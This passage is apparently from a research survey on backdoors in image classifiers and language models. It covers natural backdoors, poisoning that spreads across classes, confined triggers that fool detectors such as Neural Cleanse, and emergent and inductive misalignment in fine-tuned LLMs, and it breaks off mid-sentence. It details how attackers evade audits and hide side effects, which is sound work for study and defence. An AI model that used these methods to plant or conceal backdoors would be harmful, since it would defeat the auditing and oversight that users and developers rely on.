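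Natural backdoors can also be ordinary objects or circumstances. Reese and colleagues imagine a classifier of satellite images that has learned to associate football pitches with schools, and a country that builds a pitch on a military base to disguise it. In a real experiment, they trained a model on a collection of more than a million satellite images and compared its error rates under different conditions, such as the hour or the cloud cover, for each type of facility. They scored each difference as

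$$S = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the error rates under the two conditions, $n$ and $n'$ are the numbers of images, and $p^*$ is the error rate for both groups together. For military facilities, comparing images from between 8 and 9 o'clock with the rest gave a score of −14.3. Chance would almost never produce that in a single comparison, though they had picked the most extreme of many time windows, and the hour could stand in for something else, such as the region. In any case, a model that makes more errors at some hours than at others is a long way from one with a trigger that an attacker can apply at will.

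### What natural backdoors do to false alarms

The evaluators' other approach was to look for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged. In nine of the first 12 rounds, these made up 4 to 14% of the clean models. In Round 5, it was 36 out of 252. An auditor who flagged a model whenever at least half of the detectors did would therefore have wrongly flagged 14.3% of the clean models in that round. If 5% of the models in an audit have a backdoor and this vote catches every one of them, the share of flagged models that are in fact clean is

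$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.143}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.143} \approx 73\%$$

It is unclear how many of these false alarms come from natural backdoors. The misjudged models had often gone through more adversarial training, which exposes a model to altered inputs to make it robust. Half of the misjudged models in Round 5 had been trained on the same data set of grocery reviews, one of 11 data sets that the evaluators used. Either factor could make a model look unusual to a detector even if the model contained nothing like a trigger.

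Reese and colleagues are inconsistent on this point. They conclude from the patch search that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to interfere with the programme's metrics, but they write in their lessons learned that these vulnerabilities often led to false positives. The patch search is weak evidence either way, because it covered Round 11, where only one of 108 clean models was misjudged by at least half the detectors, so there were hardly any shared false alarms to explain. A better test, which Reese and colleagues leave to future work, would be to measure natural vulnerabilities in many clean models and see whether detectors flag the most vulnerable ones more often.

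The programme has not reported any natural backdoors in large language models. Reese and colleagues define these as harmful behaviours that a model learns from data nobody tampered with, such as toxic replies to certain phrasings. Their experiments, however, measured the models' attention to the trigger in deliberately poisoned models. The nearest thing to evidence of natural backdoors is the existence of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. A jailbreak that works on many requests behaves much like a natural trigger.

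### Whether the auditor must know the objective

Hughes and colleagues claim that defending against a good backdoor is impossible unless the defender knows the attack objective, the behaviour the attacker wants. They call a backdoor "good" if it preserves the model's abilities and ordinary behaviour, since no one would deploy a model that failed a routine audit. They argue that models contain a near-infinite number of harmless conditionals like "Respond Spanish:", so a search for arbitrary backdoors would produce many false alarms. They also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace unless the trigger is present, so a defender who does not know what to look for cannot find it.

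The argument from harmless conditionals shows that an auditor needs some standard for which conditionals to report, but not that the standard has to be the attacker's objective. For a digit classifier, the task supplies a standard, because no small mark in a corner should turn every digit into the same one. The auditor can flag such a mark without guessing which digit the attacker chose. The argument is much stronger for a general-purpose language model, where users want thousands of phrases to change the output and no specification lists them all. Even there, a person can quickly dismiss "Respond Spanish:" as harmless if the check recovers both the trigger and its effect, but can't judge a conditional if the check reports only that one exists.

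The argument that a backdoor leaves no trace is nearly true by definition, as Hughes and colleagues admit, but only for the model's behaviour on inputs without the trigger. The weights may still look abnormal, and real attackers may not be able to plant backdoors this clean. The backdoors that Hughes and colleagues planted had side effects. Compared with models given the same fine-tuning without the poison, the backdoored models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model gives truthful answers, shifted by between −7.5 and +10 points. Many backdoored models also became easy to jailbreak with tokens unrelated to the trigger.

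These side effects are of limited use to an auditor. The shifts in TruthfulQA show up in comparison with a clean twin of the model, which the defender here does not have. Hughes and colleagues also regard their backdoors as naive, so a careful attacker might avoid the side effects.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), an accompanying paper that also presents a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models, tests how hard it is to hide a backdoor's side effects. The researchers trained some models to match a frozen clean copy on ordinary inputs while still learning the backdoor. Backdoors that switch off refusals then succeeded about 9% of the time on average, compared with about 39% in similar models without the added constraint. Backdoors that make the model's tone negative succeeded about 68% of the time, excluding the largest models in the experiment, which lost much of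 their general ability. Hiding the side effects therefore seems to weaken some kinds of backdoor a lot and others only a little. These results measure how well the backdoors still worked, not whether a detector would have missed them.

A defender can also have a rough idea of a backdoor's objective without knowing anything about the attacker. A company that deploys a chatbot already has a list of things the chatbot must never do, and can search for inputs that cause them without assuming what form the trigger takes.

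The more specific the entries on such a list have to be, the more the list assumes. A defender can easily write down "answers dangerous requests" in advance. But one of the *ToxScreen* backdoors makes a model speak negatively of a particular public figure whenever he comes up. Hughes and colleagues consider it the stealthiest in their collection because a defender who does not already suspect the target is unlikely to find it. "Speaks ill of someone" would be too vague an entry, since models often criticise people for good reasons. Lamerton and Roger had the same difficulty in their audits for secret loyalties, where detection improved only when the auditor knew the politician's name.

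Even with the right entry on the list, an auditor may find a natural weakness instead of the planted one. When Hughes and colleagues searched for inputs that disable refusals in *ToxScreen*, standard prompt optimisation found generic jailbreaks rather than the triggers they had planted. They conclude that an input with a high success rate is evidence that someone can elicit the behaviour but "not proof of a planted trigger". They also found that a measurement involving the model's weights helps to distinguish planted triggers from generic jailbreaks.

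For some decisions, an auditor doesn't need to tell a backdoor from an ordinary learned feature. If a sticker makes a car's classifier misread stop signs, the car is unsafe whether or not anyone planned it. Reese and colleagues warn that natural vulnerabilities can reach worrying success rates, and suggest that tools built to find backdoors can also help find and fix ordinary safety flaws. On this view, false alarms caused by natural backdoors are useful warnings when those backdoors do harm. This doesn't help an auditor whose check keeps reporting a harmless phrase like "Respond Spanish:".

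Intent still matters for estimating who could exploit the weakness. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) notes that anyone can potentially exploit a naturally occurring adversarial example, while the backdoors it constructs work only for someone who holds a secret key. Outside testers might therefore find a natural weakness before it does damage, but they have almost no chance of finding a backdoor of this kind.

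Intent also affects what the auditor should do next. A natural weakness calls for better training data, but a planted one means that somebody had access to the data, the training program or the weights. That person may have left other backdoors in the same model or in others from the same supplier.

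## How a backdoor spreads from one class to others in image classifiers

A backdoor often affects more classes than the attacker poisoned. It can spread over source classes. For example, if an attacker teaches a network to label cats with a sticker as "truck", the network may also label dogs with the sticker as "truck". A backdoor can also spread over target classes. Poison that teaches the network to output "truck" in response to one trigger can make it easier to teach the network to output "bus" in response to another. An attacker can also confine a backdoor to a single source class. Tests that work well in one of these situations can fail badly in another, and the auditor rarely knows which one applies.

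### Spread over source classes

In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured how far a trigger spreads on GTSRB, a set of about 39,000 training images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They stamped a small box on 200 images of one class, relabeled them as the target class and trained a network on the result. The box then made the network predict the target class for 99.6% of images from the poisoned class and 54.6% of images from all classes combined, although the 200 images made up only 0.5% of the training data.

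Poisoning more classes spread the backdoor further than poisoning more images of the same class. Poisoning 200 images from each of ten classes made the box work on 95.8% of all images, while poisoning 2,000 images from a single class made it work on 67.1%.

Tang and colleagues also stamped the box on random images that belonged to none of the 43 classes. Even the network trained with the box on only one kind of sign gave 98.7% of these images the target label. It had apparently learned to treat the box as evidence for the target class, whatever else the picture showed. The training data contained no counterexamples, since every stamped image had the target label.

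### Spread over target classes

Most attacks fix the target class before training. A universal backdoor instead lets the attacker pick any class as the target while using the model, with a separate trigger for each. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, estimate that attacking every class separately with earlier methods, which need hundreds of poisoned images per target class, would require poisoning over 10% of a large data set.

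They reduced this cost through inter-class transfer, the effect by which strengthening a backdoor on some target classes strengthens it on others. For two sets of classes $A$ and $B$ with no class in common, they define it as

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathrm{ASR}_a \uparrow \;\Longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \mathrm{ASR}_b \uparrow$$

Here $\mathrm{ASR}_a$ is the share of test images that the model classifies as $a$ when the trigger for $a$ is added, and the upward arrow means an increase. The formula means that raising the average attack success rate on $A$ raises it on $B$. Both averages would also rise if the attacker added poison to both sets, so a test of transfer has to keep the poison in $B$ fixed and change only the poison in $A$.

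Schneider and colleagues ran such a test on ImageNet-1K, a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images. They put 100 classes in $B$ and poisoned exactly one image in each, then added increasing amounts of poison to the other 900 classes, $A$. Attack success on $B$ rose from almost nothing to over 70%. When they instead used unrelated random triggers for the classes, adding poison to $A$ did not increase attack success on $B$.

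The effect persisted when far fewer classes were poisoned. With 4,600 poisoned images in total, success on $B$ was 72.8% when $A$ contained 900 classes and 67.7% when it contained only 100. Each class in the smaller $A$ had about 45 poisoned images instead of 5, so the total amount of poison seems to matter more than the number of poisoned classes. Tang and colleagues had found the reverse for spread over source classes.

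The table below gives the attack success rate averaged over all 1,000 target classes. The 2026 follow-up *IU* used the same data set and type of network, but with triggers that are hard to see.

| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned images per class | Related visible patches (Schneider and colleagues) | Unrelated visible patches (Schneider and colleagues) | Related faint triggers (*IU*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
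| 0.16% | 2 | 80.1% | 0.1% | 72.0% |
| 0.39% | 5 | 95.5% | 2.1% | 85.8% |
| 0.62% | 8 | 95.7% | 100% | 93.8% |

With eight poisoned images per class, an attacker can target every class without any transfer, and unrelated triggers do slightly better than related ones. With two per class, the attack works only if the triggers are related.

*IU* reports an attack success rate of 91.3% with 0.62% of the data poisoned. With 0.16% poisoned, the rate was 72.0%, or 79.4% on a larger network. The abstract combines figures from these separate runs, giving success of "up to 91.3%" under poisoning rates "as low as 0.16%". Some of the attack's success may not come from the poison, because the triggers were optimised to fool an ordinary network. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) found that similarly optimised changes fooled clean networks 41 to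 76% of the time and poisoned networks 82 to 97% of the time.

Success rates also vary widely between classes, which the averages don't show. In Schneider and colleagues' attack with two poisoned images per class, the trigger for the median class worked 98% of the time, but at least one class had a trigger that never worked. *IU* reports success of at least 90% for 814 target classes and below 50% for 45. An auditor who checked only one target class could pick one for which the backdoor rarely works.

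### Why poison for one class helps with another

Khaddaj and colleagues' view of a trigger as just another feature of the data helps to explain inter-class transfer. A classifier's last layer gives each class $k$ a score $w_k^\top \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ lists the features the network found in the image and $w_k$ says how much each one counts towards class $k$. If the trigger for class $b$ shifts the features by $v_b$, the model outputs $b$ when

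$$(w_b - w_k)^\top\left(\phi(x) + v_b\right) > 0 \quad \text{for every other class } k$$

Similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, rely on many of the same features, so their weights $w$ are similar. If their triggers also share parts, every poisoned image for one breed trains the network to respond to parts of the other breed's trigger. The shift $v_b$ for the other breed $b$ then already points roughly towards dogs before the network has been trained on any poisoned images for $b$. A single such image may be enough for the network to learn the rest of the shift.

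Several results fit this account. Unrelated triggers, which share no parts, showed no transfer. In *IU*, average success fell from 91.3% to 15.1% when the triggers of similar classes were not coordinated. This is weaker evidence than Schneider and colleagues' test, because the *IU* run changed the triggers of all the classes at once and did not separate $A$ from $B$. Coordination mattered much less when the triggers were easier to see, raising success from 83.9% to 93.1%. Transfer seems to help most when the network would struggle to learn each trigger separately.

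*IU* also reports poor results on CIFAR-10, which it attributes to the small number of classes that can reinforce one another. At poisoning rates that work out to eight images per class, the attack's success rate was 23.3% on CIFAR-10 and 93.8% on ImageNet-1K. The two data sets differ in many other ways, including image size, so the number of classes may not be the only reason. On a vision transformer, a different type of network from the one used to prepare the triggers, success at the lowest poisoning rate was only 5.1%. A vision transformer may represent similarities between classes differently, which would make the common parts less useful.

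Inter-class transfer makes it risky to protect only the classes that matter most. A company might check every training image labelled "stop sign" and ignore those labelled "tree", but poison in the "tree" images can strengthen an attack on stop signs. Schneider and colleagues conclude that protecting one class requires protecting the whole data set. They also point out that SPECTRE, a data-cleaning method, removes examples from only one class, so it could remove at most 0.1% of their poison.

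### A backdoor confined to one source class

An attacker may want a trigger to work on all inputs or only on some. *FreeEagle* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a face recognition system. An attacker who sells access to anyone would want the trigger to work on every face, but one who wants to be the only user would confine it to their own face, so that other people could not use the trigger even if they discovered it.

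Tang and colleagues confined a backdoor to one source class by adding cover images, which have the trigger but keep their correct labels and so teach the network to ignore the trigger outside that class. In one run, 2% of the training images were signs from the source class, stamped with the trigger and given the target label, and only 0.1%, or about 40 images, were cover images. The trigger worked on 97.0% of images from the source class, while the network misclassified 12.1% of stamped images from other classes. With 1% cover images, these figures were 98.0% and 4.7%. That network misclassified 3.5% of ordinary test images, so the trigger had almost no effect outside its source class.

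Many detectors miss confined backdoors because they are designed to find triggers that override everything else in the picture. Neural Cleanse, a well-known trigger reconstruction method, searches for a small pattern that makes the network assign images of every class to the same target class. If the real trigger works on only one class, no small pattern does this, and the target class looks like any other. Tang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on 1,376 networks with confined backdoors and found that it flagged the true target class in 6.5% of them. In a separate test with unconfined triggers, the target class began to stand out once the trigger worked on about half of all images.

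They compared four checks on traffic signs, with each check set to catch 95% of the backdoors or triggered images:

| Check | What it expects | False alarms if the trigger works on every class | False alarms if it works on one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | One small pattern works on images of every class | 9.4% | 95.3% |
| STRIP | The target label survives when the defender blends a triggered image with others | 1.8% | 75.4% |
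| SentiNet | The suspicious part of an image also changes the label of other images | 0.1% | 82.6% |
| Activation Clustering | Triggered images look unlike ordinary target images inside the network | 0% | 77.5% |

Neural Cleanse did no better than chance against confined backdoors, since flagging 95% of everything at random would also give a 95% false alarm rate. Telling STRIP which source class to use for the blending lowered its false alarm rate only to 54.2%. Activation Clustering failed because the network's internal response to a confined trigger also depends on the object in the picture, so the triggered images no longer form a separate group.

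### Detectors built for confined backdoors

Tang and colleagues' detector examines the training images of each class and tests whether the network's responses look like one group or a mixture of two. It uses statistics from all the classes to tell a real second group from ordinary variation, such as differences in lighting. On traffic signs, it caught 95% of the confined backdoors and wrongly flagged 0.15% of classes. But it needs the poisoned training data, and it looks for classes that differ from the rest. With a small clean data set, it began to miss some target classes once the attacker used eight or more triggers, each with its own target. More clean data helped only while the attacker targeted fewer than half the classes.

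They did not consider this limit very serious, because targeting more than half of ImageNet's classes lowered the network's accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1% and the attack's success rate from 99.3% to 58.4%. Universal backdoors make this much less reassuring. When Schneider and colleagues targeted all 1,000 classes, their network classified 68.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 68.5% for a network trained without poison.

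Fu and colleagues' detector needs the model's weights but no data. For each class, it constructs artificial internal features that the network strongly associates with that class, and records how much probability the network gives to each of the other classes. If an attacker has linked a source class to a target class, the target's probability should be slightly too high. In *FreeEagle*'s tests on traffic signs, this method detected 99% of patch backdoors when the trigger worked on every class and 89% when it worked only on certain classes, with about 3% false alarms. Neural Cleanse's detection rate fell from 100% to 21%. The new method's rate fell more on CIFAR-10 than on traffic signs, from 98% to 71%.

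Looking at pairs of classes also causes false alarms, because some pairs are naturally similar. Even a clean network gives "cat" an unusually high probability when given the artificial features for "dog". The method also averages over source classes before looking for a suspicious target, which dilutes the signal from a single abnormal pair.

### Testing a candidate trigger on a sample of classes

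Suppose an auditor already has a candidate trigger, perhaps from trigger reconstruction, for a classifier with 1,000 classes. They choose 20 classes at random, stamp the trigger on images from each, and watch for changed labels. If the trigger works on $K$ of $N$ source classes and the auditor tests $n$, the probability that the sample contains no affected class is

$$\Pr(\text{miss}) = \binom{N-K}{n} \bigg/ \binom{N}{n} \approx \left(1 - \frac{K}{N}\right)^{n}$$

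This assumes that the auditor always notices the backdoor when they test an affected class.

| Affected source classes | Chance that a test of 20 classes misses the backdoor | Classes to test for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 950 |
| 10 | 82% | 258 |
| 50 | 35% | 57 |
| 200 | 1.1% | 14 |

The test will therefore almost certainly find a widespread backdoor but is almost worthless against a confined one. A clean result rules out little unless the auditor has another reason to think that the trigger spreads. The 98% figure would be too pessimistic if the attacker had confined the backdoor carelessly. In Tang and colleagues' run with the fewest cover images, 12% of stamped images from other classes were misclassified. At that rate, an auditor might notice that many of the misclassified images had been given the same label.

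Testing two images from each of the 1,000 classes is better than testing 100 images from each of 20 classes, and both plans use 2,000 images. If a confined trigger works on 97% of images from its source class, the probability that it fails on both images from that class is $0.03^2$, or about 0.1%. A few labels will change for reasons other than a backdoor, so the auditor should retest those classes with more images. The main obstacle is obtaining clean images of every class, which could be hard for a face recognition system that covers hundreds of thousands of people.

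Even a thorough test of one trigger covers only that trigger. In a universal backdoor with 1,000 targets, the other 999 triggers would remain.

### Audits that cover both cases

An auditor without a candidate trigger has to search for one, and has to check source classes separately to find a backdoor confined to some of them. A classifier with 1,000 classes has 999,000 ordered pairs of source and target, too many for a slow search on each. Neural Cleanse took about ten hours on the 43-class traffic sign network even though it pools the source classes, while Fu and colleagues' method took 18 minutes. They estimated that their method takes about 20 seconds per class. At that rate, 1,000 classes would take less than six hours, but they tested it on at most 43.

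The auditor also needs a standard for deciding which results are abnormal. Many detectors look for classes that are outliers among the others in the same model, but this test is poorly suited to a universal backdoor, which may leave no unaffected classes for comparison. Fu and colleagues' method has the same weakness because it looks for one target class that stands out. *IU* reports that two recent detectors, BARBIE and MM-BD, classified all of the paper's backdoored models as clean.

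Comparing each pair of classes with the same pair in trusted clean models would avoid this problem and account for natural similarities, such as that between cats and dogs. An audit meant to cover both confined and universal backdoors should therefore test each source class separately and compare the results with those from clean models. If the auditor has a candidate trigger, this requires little more than a few clean images of every class. Otherwise, it also requires trusted reference models and a fast search over class pairs, and none of the detectors described here combines the two.

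## How a backdoor spreads across prompts, topics and behaviours in language models

Language models have no fixed classes, so a backdoor can spread across prompts, topics and behaviours rather than from class to class. Variants of the trigger that the attacker never used in training may also work. The trigger may work on topics or tasks that the poisoned examples did not cover. The payload may also broaden, so that a model trained to write insecure code after a trigger gives dangerous medical advice after it too.

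Let $R(t,c,b)$ be the share of answers that show behaviour $b$ when a prompt from context $c$ contains trigger $t$. A backdoor has spread to a combination $(t,c,b)$ that was absent from its training data if

$$R(t,c,b) \gg R(\varnothing,c,b) \quad \text{and} \quad R(t,c,b) \gg R_{\text{clean}}(t,c,b)$$

Here $\varnothing$ means the prompt has no trigger, and $R_{\text{clean}}$ is the rate for a model without the backdoor. Comparing with $\varnothing$ rules out a model that misbehaves all the time, and comparing with a clean model rules out a phrase that would have the same effect on any model.

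### Variants of the trigger

Hughes and colleagues trained some of their *ToxScreen* models on a pool of phrases referring to Joe Biden, such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", and tested them with "Joe Biden", which was not in the training data. In the open model Llama-3.1-8B, phrases referring to Donald Trump and Barack Obama also switched off refusals, in up to 97% of cases. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general.

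The 97% partly reflects how easy this model was to jailbreak. In a backdoored version of the model, the median unrelated string got harmful answers 53% of the time. But the other presidents' names looked like planted triggers on the weight measurement that Hughes and colleagues use to tell such triggers from generic jailbreaks. This supports their interpretation.

Saxena (2026) tested reworded triggers in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*. He fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B on harmful medical advice, with every request in the training data telling the model to put its reply between a start tag and an end tag. He then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to medicine. With the original instruction, 21.8% of the answers were clearly harmful or hostile. The rate was 11.2% and 10.0% with two rewordings of the instruction, and less than 0.2% without it.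 He trained a second model on bad advice with an instruction to begin the reply with "it looks like a duck". The rate for this model was 17.5% with that phrase and 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck".

Saxena concludes that the models respond to a trigger's meaning, whereas changing a single character can disable an ordinary backdoor. The contrast is doubtful, since Microsoft found that fragments and corrupted versions of ordinary triggers often work too. In the duck test, Saxena compared the phrases with prompts that had no trigger, so the model may have responded to the instruction to start with a set phrase rather than to the phrase's meaning. Allowing for rounding, the duck rates are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests 80 answers per phrase rather than the 400 the paper describes. If so, the count for "quacks" was only five answers higher than for "looks".

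Attackers can encourage this kind of spread. *GREAT* (2025) presents an attack on training from human feedback that uses a family of emotional triggers and reports that the attack generalises to unseen triggers much better than earlier attacks.

Attackers can also try to prevent this spread by training on near misses, which are prompts close to the trigger paired with ordinary replies. Near misses made up about 5% of the training examples for the test backdoors in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026). They serve the same purpose as the cover images that confine a backdoor to one class of traffic signs. They did not remove every trace of the spread, because some near misses still stood out under the paper's detector.

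### New prompts and new tasks

Hughes and colleagues trained their refusal-removing backdoors on harmful requests from one collection, BeaverTails, and measured success on another, HarmBench. For each model, the table gives the share of harmful requests it answered with the strongest of these backdoors.

| Model | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 38% |
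| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 22% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23% | 82% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45% | 79% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 40% |

Hughes and colleagues then tested 100 prompts from each of three more collections, which they had not used for training or for choosing models. They report in their LessWrong post that the attack still worked on all of them. This means less for Qwen3-4B, where the trigger added only nine percentage points to begin with. All of these collections consist of harmful requests, so the result shows that a backdoor can spread to new wordings and subjects, but not that it can spread to a different kind of task.

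In the same post, Hughes and colleagues describe a backdoor that spread more widely. They trained a model to classify code as "safe" when a trigger word was present, and the word also made the model classify other material as safe. They give no figures for this, and the safety-label experiments in their paper use harmful prompts instead of code, so the evidence is weaker than for the refusal results. The finding is still plausible, because the trigger in Tang and colleagues' traffic-sign classifiers also worked on pictures that were not signs.

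### A narrow payload that becomes a broad one

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. On questions unrelated to code, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. This broad misbehaviour after narrow training is called emergent misalignment. In one version of the experiment, the training data paired the insecure code with a trigger, and the models showed the broad misbehaviour only when the trigger was present. The backdoor's payload was therefore much broader than the insecure code in the poisoned data.

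Later work supports the finding that training on a narrow domain can cause broader misalignment even without a trigger. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of prompts outside the training domain.

Saxena trained three open models on harmful advice in which every request included the tag instruction as a trigger, then asked the same open questions with and without it. The table shows the share of misaligned answers without the trigger, then with it.

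| Harmful advice in training | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.0% → 22.8% | 0.2% → 13.0% | 1.0% → 12.2% |
| Finance | 16.3% → 40.0% | 13.8% → 21.3% | 6.3% → 32.5% |
| Sports | 2.5% → 25.0% | 1.3% → 8.8% | 2.5% → 26.3% |

Models trained on the medical advice without a trigger gave misaligned answers 9.5 to 23.5% of the time. The trigger therefore hid the misbehaviour without reducing it much. The training data contained no benign examples to show the models how to behave without the trigger. Adding benign medical examples hardly changed the results.

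The finance models also misbehaved without the trigger. Saxena suggests, but did not test, that ideas such as risk and return are so common in general knowledge that a model cannot easily keep bad financial advice separate.

A trigger can also arise without anyone choosing one. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. With only 20% insecure code in the data, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from GPT-4o without this fine-tuning.

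In another experiment, 20% of the training data were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. This rate is low, but the backdoor had spread in all three ways at once. The cue was a fishing trip instead of a fish dish, the context was no longer cooking, and the misbehaviour went beyond poisonous recipes.

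Dubiński and colleagues point out that misaligned examples in real training data, whether accidental or planted, are normally mixed with benign data. An attacker who poisons a small part of a data set may therefore create a backdoor without designing a trigger, because any distinctive feature of the poisoned examples can become one.

### Backdoors that are missing from the training data

Harmless data can have similar effects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (December 2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the user asks for a bird species and the model gives an obsolete 19th-century name. The model then responded on other subjects as if it were the 19th century. It listed the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38.

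The researchers next wrote 90 questions and answers about details that fit Adolf Hitler's biography but are individually harmless, such as a liking for Wagner. A model trained on them took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. When the researchers gave these examples a distinctive format and mixed them with ordinary ones, which made up 97% of the data, the persona appeared only when that format was used.

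The format is an ordinary trigger, since it occurs in the training data. Betley and colleagues define an inductive backdoor as one where neither the trigger nor the behaviour occurs in the training data, so the model has to infer both by generalising. Their main example comes from the *Terminator* films. The first film is set in 1984 and has a malevolent Terminator, while the same actor plays a benevolent one in the sequels. They trained GPT-4.1 only on the later character's benevolent goals. When a prompt said the year was 1984, the model adopted malevolent goals, although no training example mentioned that year.

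In a second example, the triggers are strings of digits with a number in a fixed position, and that number decides which American president the model imitates. In "57201609", the 16 stands for the 16th president, Abraham Lincoln. The researchers left some presidents out of the training data and tested whether the model would still imitate them when given their triggers. It did in some training runs but not in others. In the successful runs, accuracy on the missing presidents jumped from chance to 100% during the second pass through the data. There was no matching jump in the training loss, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed.

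| Backdoor | Is the trigger in the data? | Is the behaviour in the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Acts maliciously in 2027, after training on examples of this | Yes | Yes |
| Hitler persona with a special format | Yes | Only harmless personal facts |
| Malevolent Terminator in 1984 | No | No |
| A president missing from the data | No, but those of other presidents are | No, but other presidents' behaviour is |

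Later work supports parts of this. Betley and colleagues repeated selected experiments on open models. Dubiński and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the original paper, retrained the Hitler backdoor in GPT-4.1, and the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers when the format was present. Saxena independently found that tags like those in the Hitler experiment can hide misalignment in smaller models, even without the 97% of ordinary data. These studies concern backdoors whose trigger is in the data, so they do not confirm the *Terminator* result.

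Inductive backdoors are hard to catch by filtering the training data. A search of the *Terminator* data for "1984" or for malevolent goals would find nothing. A reviewer who checked each example in the Hitler data for harmful content would have no reason to remove one about liking Wagner.

Some filters might still work. Ninety personal questions in the same odd format might well stand out as a group. Khaddaj and colleagues' method for images looks for training examples that reinforce one another, and it can be used without knowing the trigger or the payload. It is unclear whether a similar method would work here, because Betley and colleagues did not test any defences. They also did not test whether their data would have the same effect if it made up only a small part of a realistic training run.

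### More places to notice a fault

Spread can help an auditor of the finished model. The auditor doesn't need the exact trigger if a variant works, and doesn't need to guess the attacker's topic or payload if any of a wide range of questions gets a bad answer. If a share $r$ of answers are misaligned and the auditor reads $n$ of them, the chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

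If answers are treated as independent, an auditor who sampled 20 answers without any trigger would have a 73 to 97% chance of finding the problem in Saxena's finance models and a 4% chance in his Llama model with medical advice. Fine-tuning on bad financial advice would therefore be a poor choice for an attacker who wants to pass an audit.

An auditor who has found a working cue may still have to read many answers to see a misaligned one. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 benign examples. With the Python instruction, the model still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, ten times as often as without it. An auditor using this instruction would have to read about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned one, compared with 12 for the model trained on 20% insecure code.

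An attacker who controls training can also try to limit the spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that unsafe behaviour usually spreads less to other domains if fine-tuning changes only the last three layers of a model. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, describe a training penalty that confines a behaviour to the prompt it was trained with. Both papers present their techniques as ways to make training safer, but the techniques could equally help to hide a backdoor. Using them this way may have a drawback, as it did when Hughes and colleagues tried to hide the side effects of their *ToxScreen* backdoors.

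### Predicting how far a backdoor will spread

No known rule predicts how far a given backdoor will spread. Betley and colleagues offer a Bayesian explanation of the bird experiment, which they describe as post hoc. Compare the hypothesis $H_b$ that the model is always in the 19th century with the hypothesis $H_n$ that it is there only when someone asks about birds. After training on data $D$,

$$\frac{P(H_b \mid D)}{P(H_n \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_b)}{P(D \mid H_n)} \times \frac{P(H_b)}{P(H_n)}$$

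Every training example asks about birds, so both hypotheses fit the data equally well and the first ratio on the right is about 1. The result therefore depends on the second ratio, which favours the broad hypothesis because the model was trained on many texts by people from the 19th century and none by people who belong to that century only when they name birds.

Saxena's medical models show why it is hard to predict how far a backdoor will spread. All of their training examples included the tag instruction, so the data fitted "always give harmful answers" and "give harmful answers after the tag instruction" equally well. In this case the models learned the second, narrower rule. Predicting the spread would require knowing in advance which rule a model will learn.

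Zhao and colleagues have a partial answer. They fine-tuned two models to show four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or flattering the user, under 15 different system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message). This gave 120 fine-tuned models. They measured how narrowly each behaviour stayed with its training prompt as

$$\Delta = B(s_{\text{train}}) - \operatorname*{mean}_{s \neq s_{\text{train}}} B(s)$$

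where $B(s)$ is how strongly the behaviour appears under prompt $s$. Before training, they also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal state from its state under the default prompt. The greater this distance, the more narrowly the behaviour stayed with its prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Behaviour trained under "You are a helpful assistant", for example, spread widely.

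An intervention also supports the idea. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it did to the default one, flattery later trained under the playful prompt had a $\Delta$ of 5.6 points instead of 26.0. For goblins, $\Delta$ fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. The theory may explain why the bird names spread and the medical advice did not. A plain question is probably closer to the default than an instruction about tags is, but nobody seems to have measured this. The correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 leave roughly half to two thirds of the variation unexplained.

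Mukherjee and colleagues studied spread between topics. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one domain and compared the rate of such answers there, $p_{\text{in}}$, with the rate in another domain, $p_{\text{out}}$. With $\Phi^{-1}$ as the inverse of the normal distribution function, the results lay close to a straight line:

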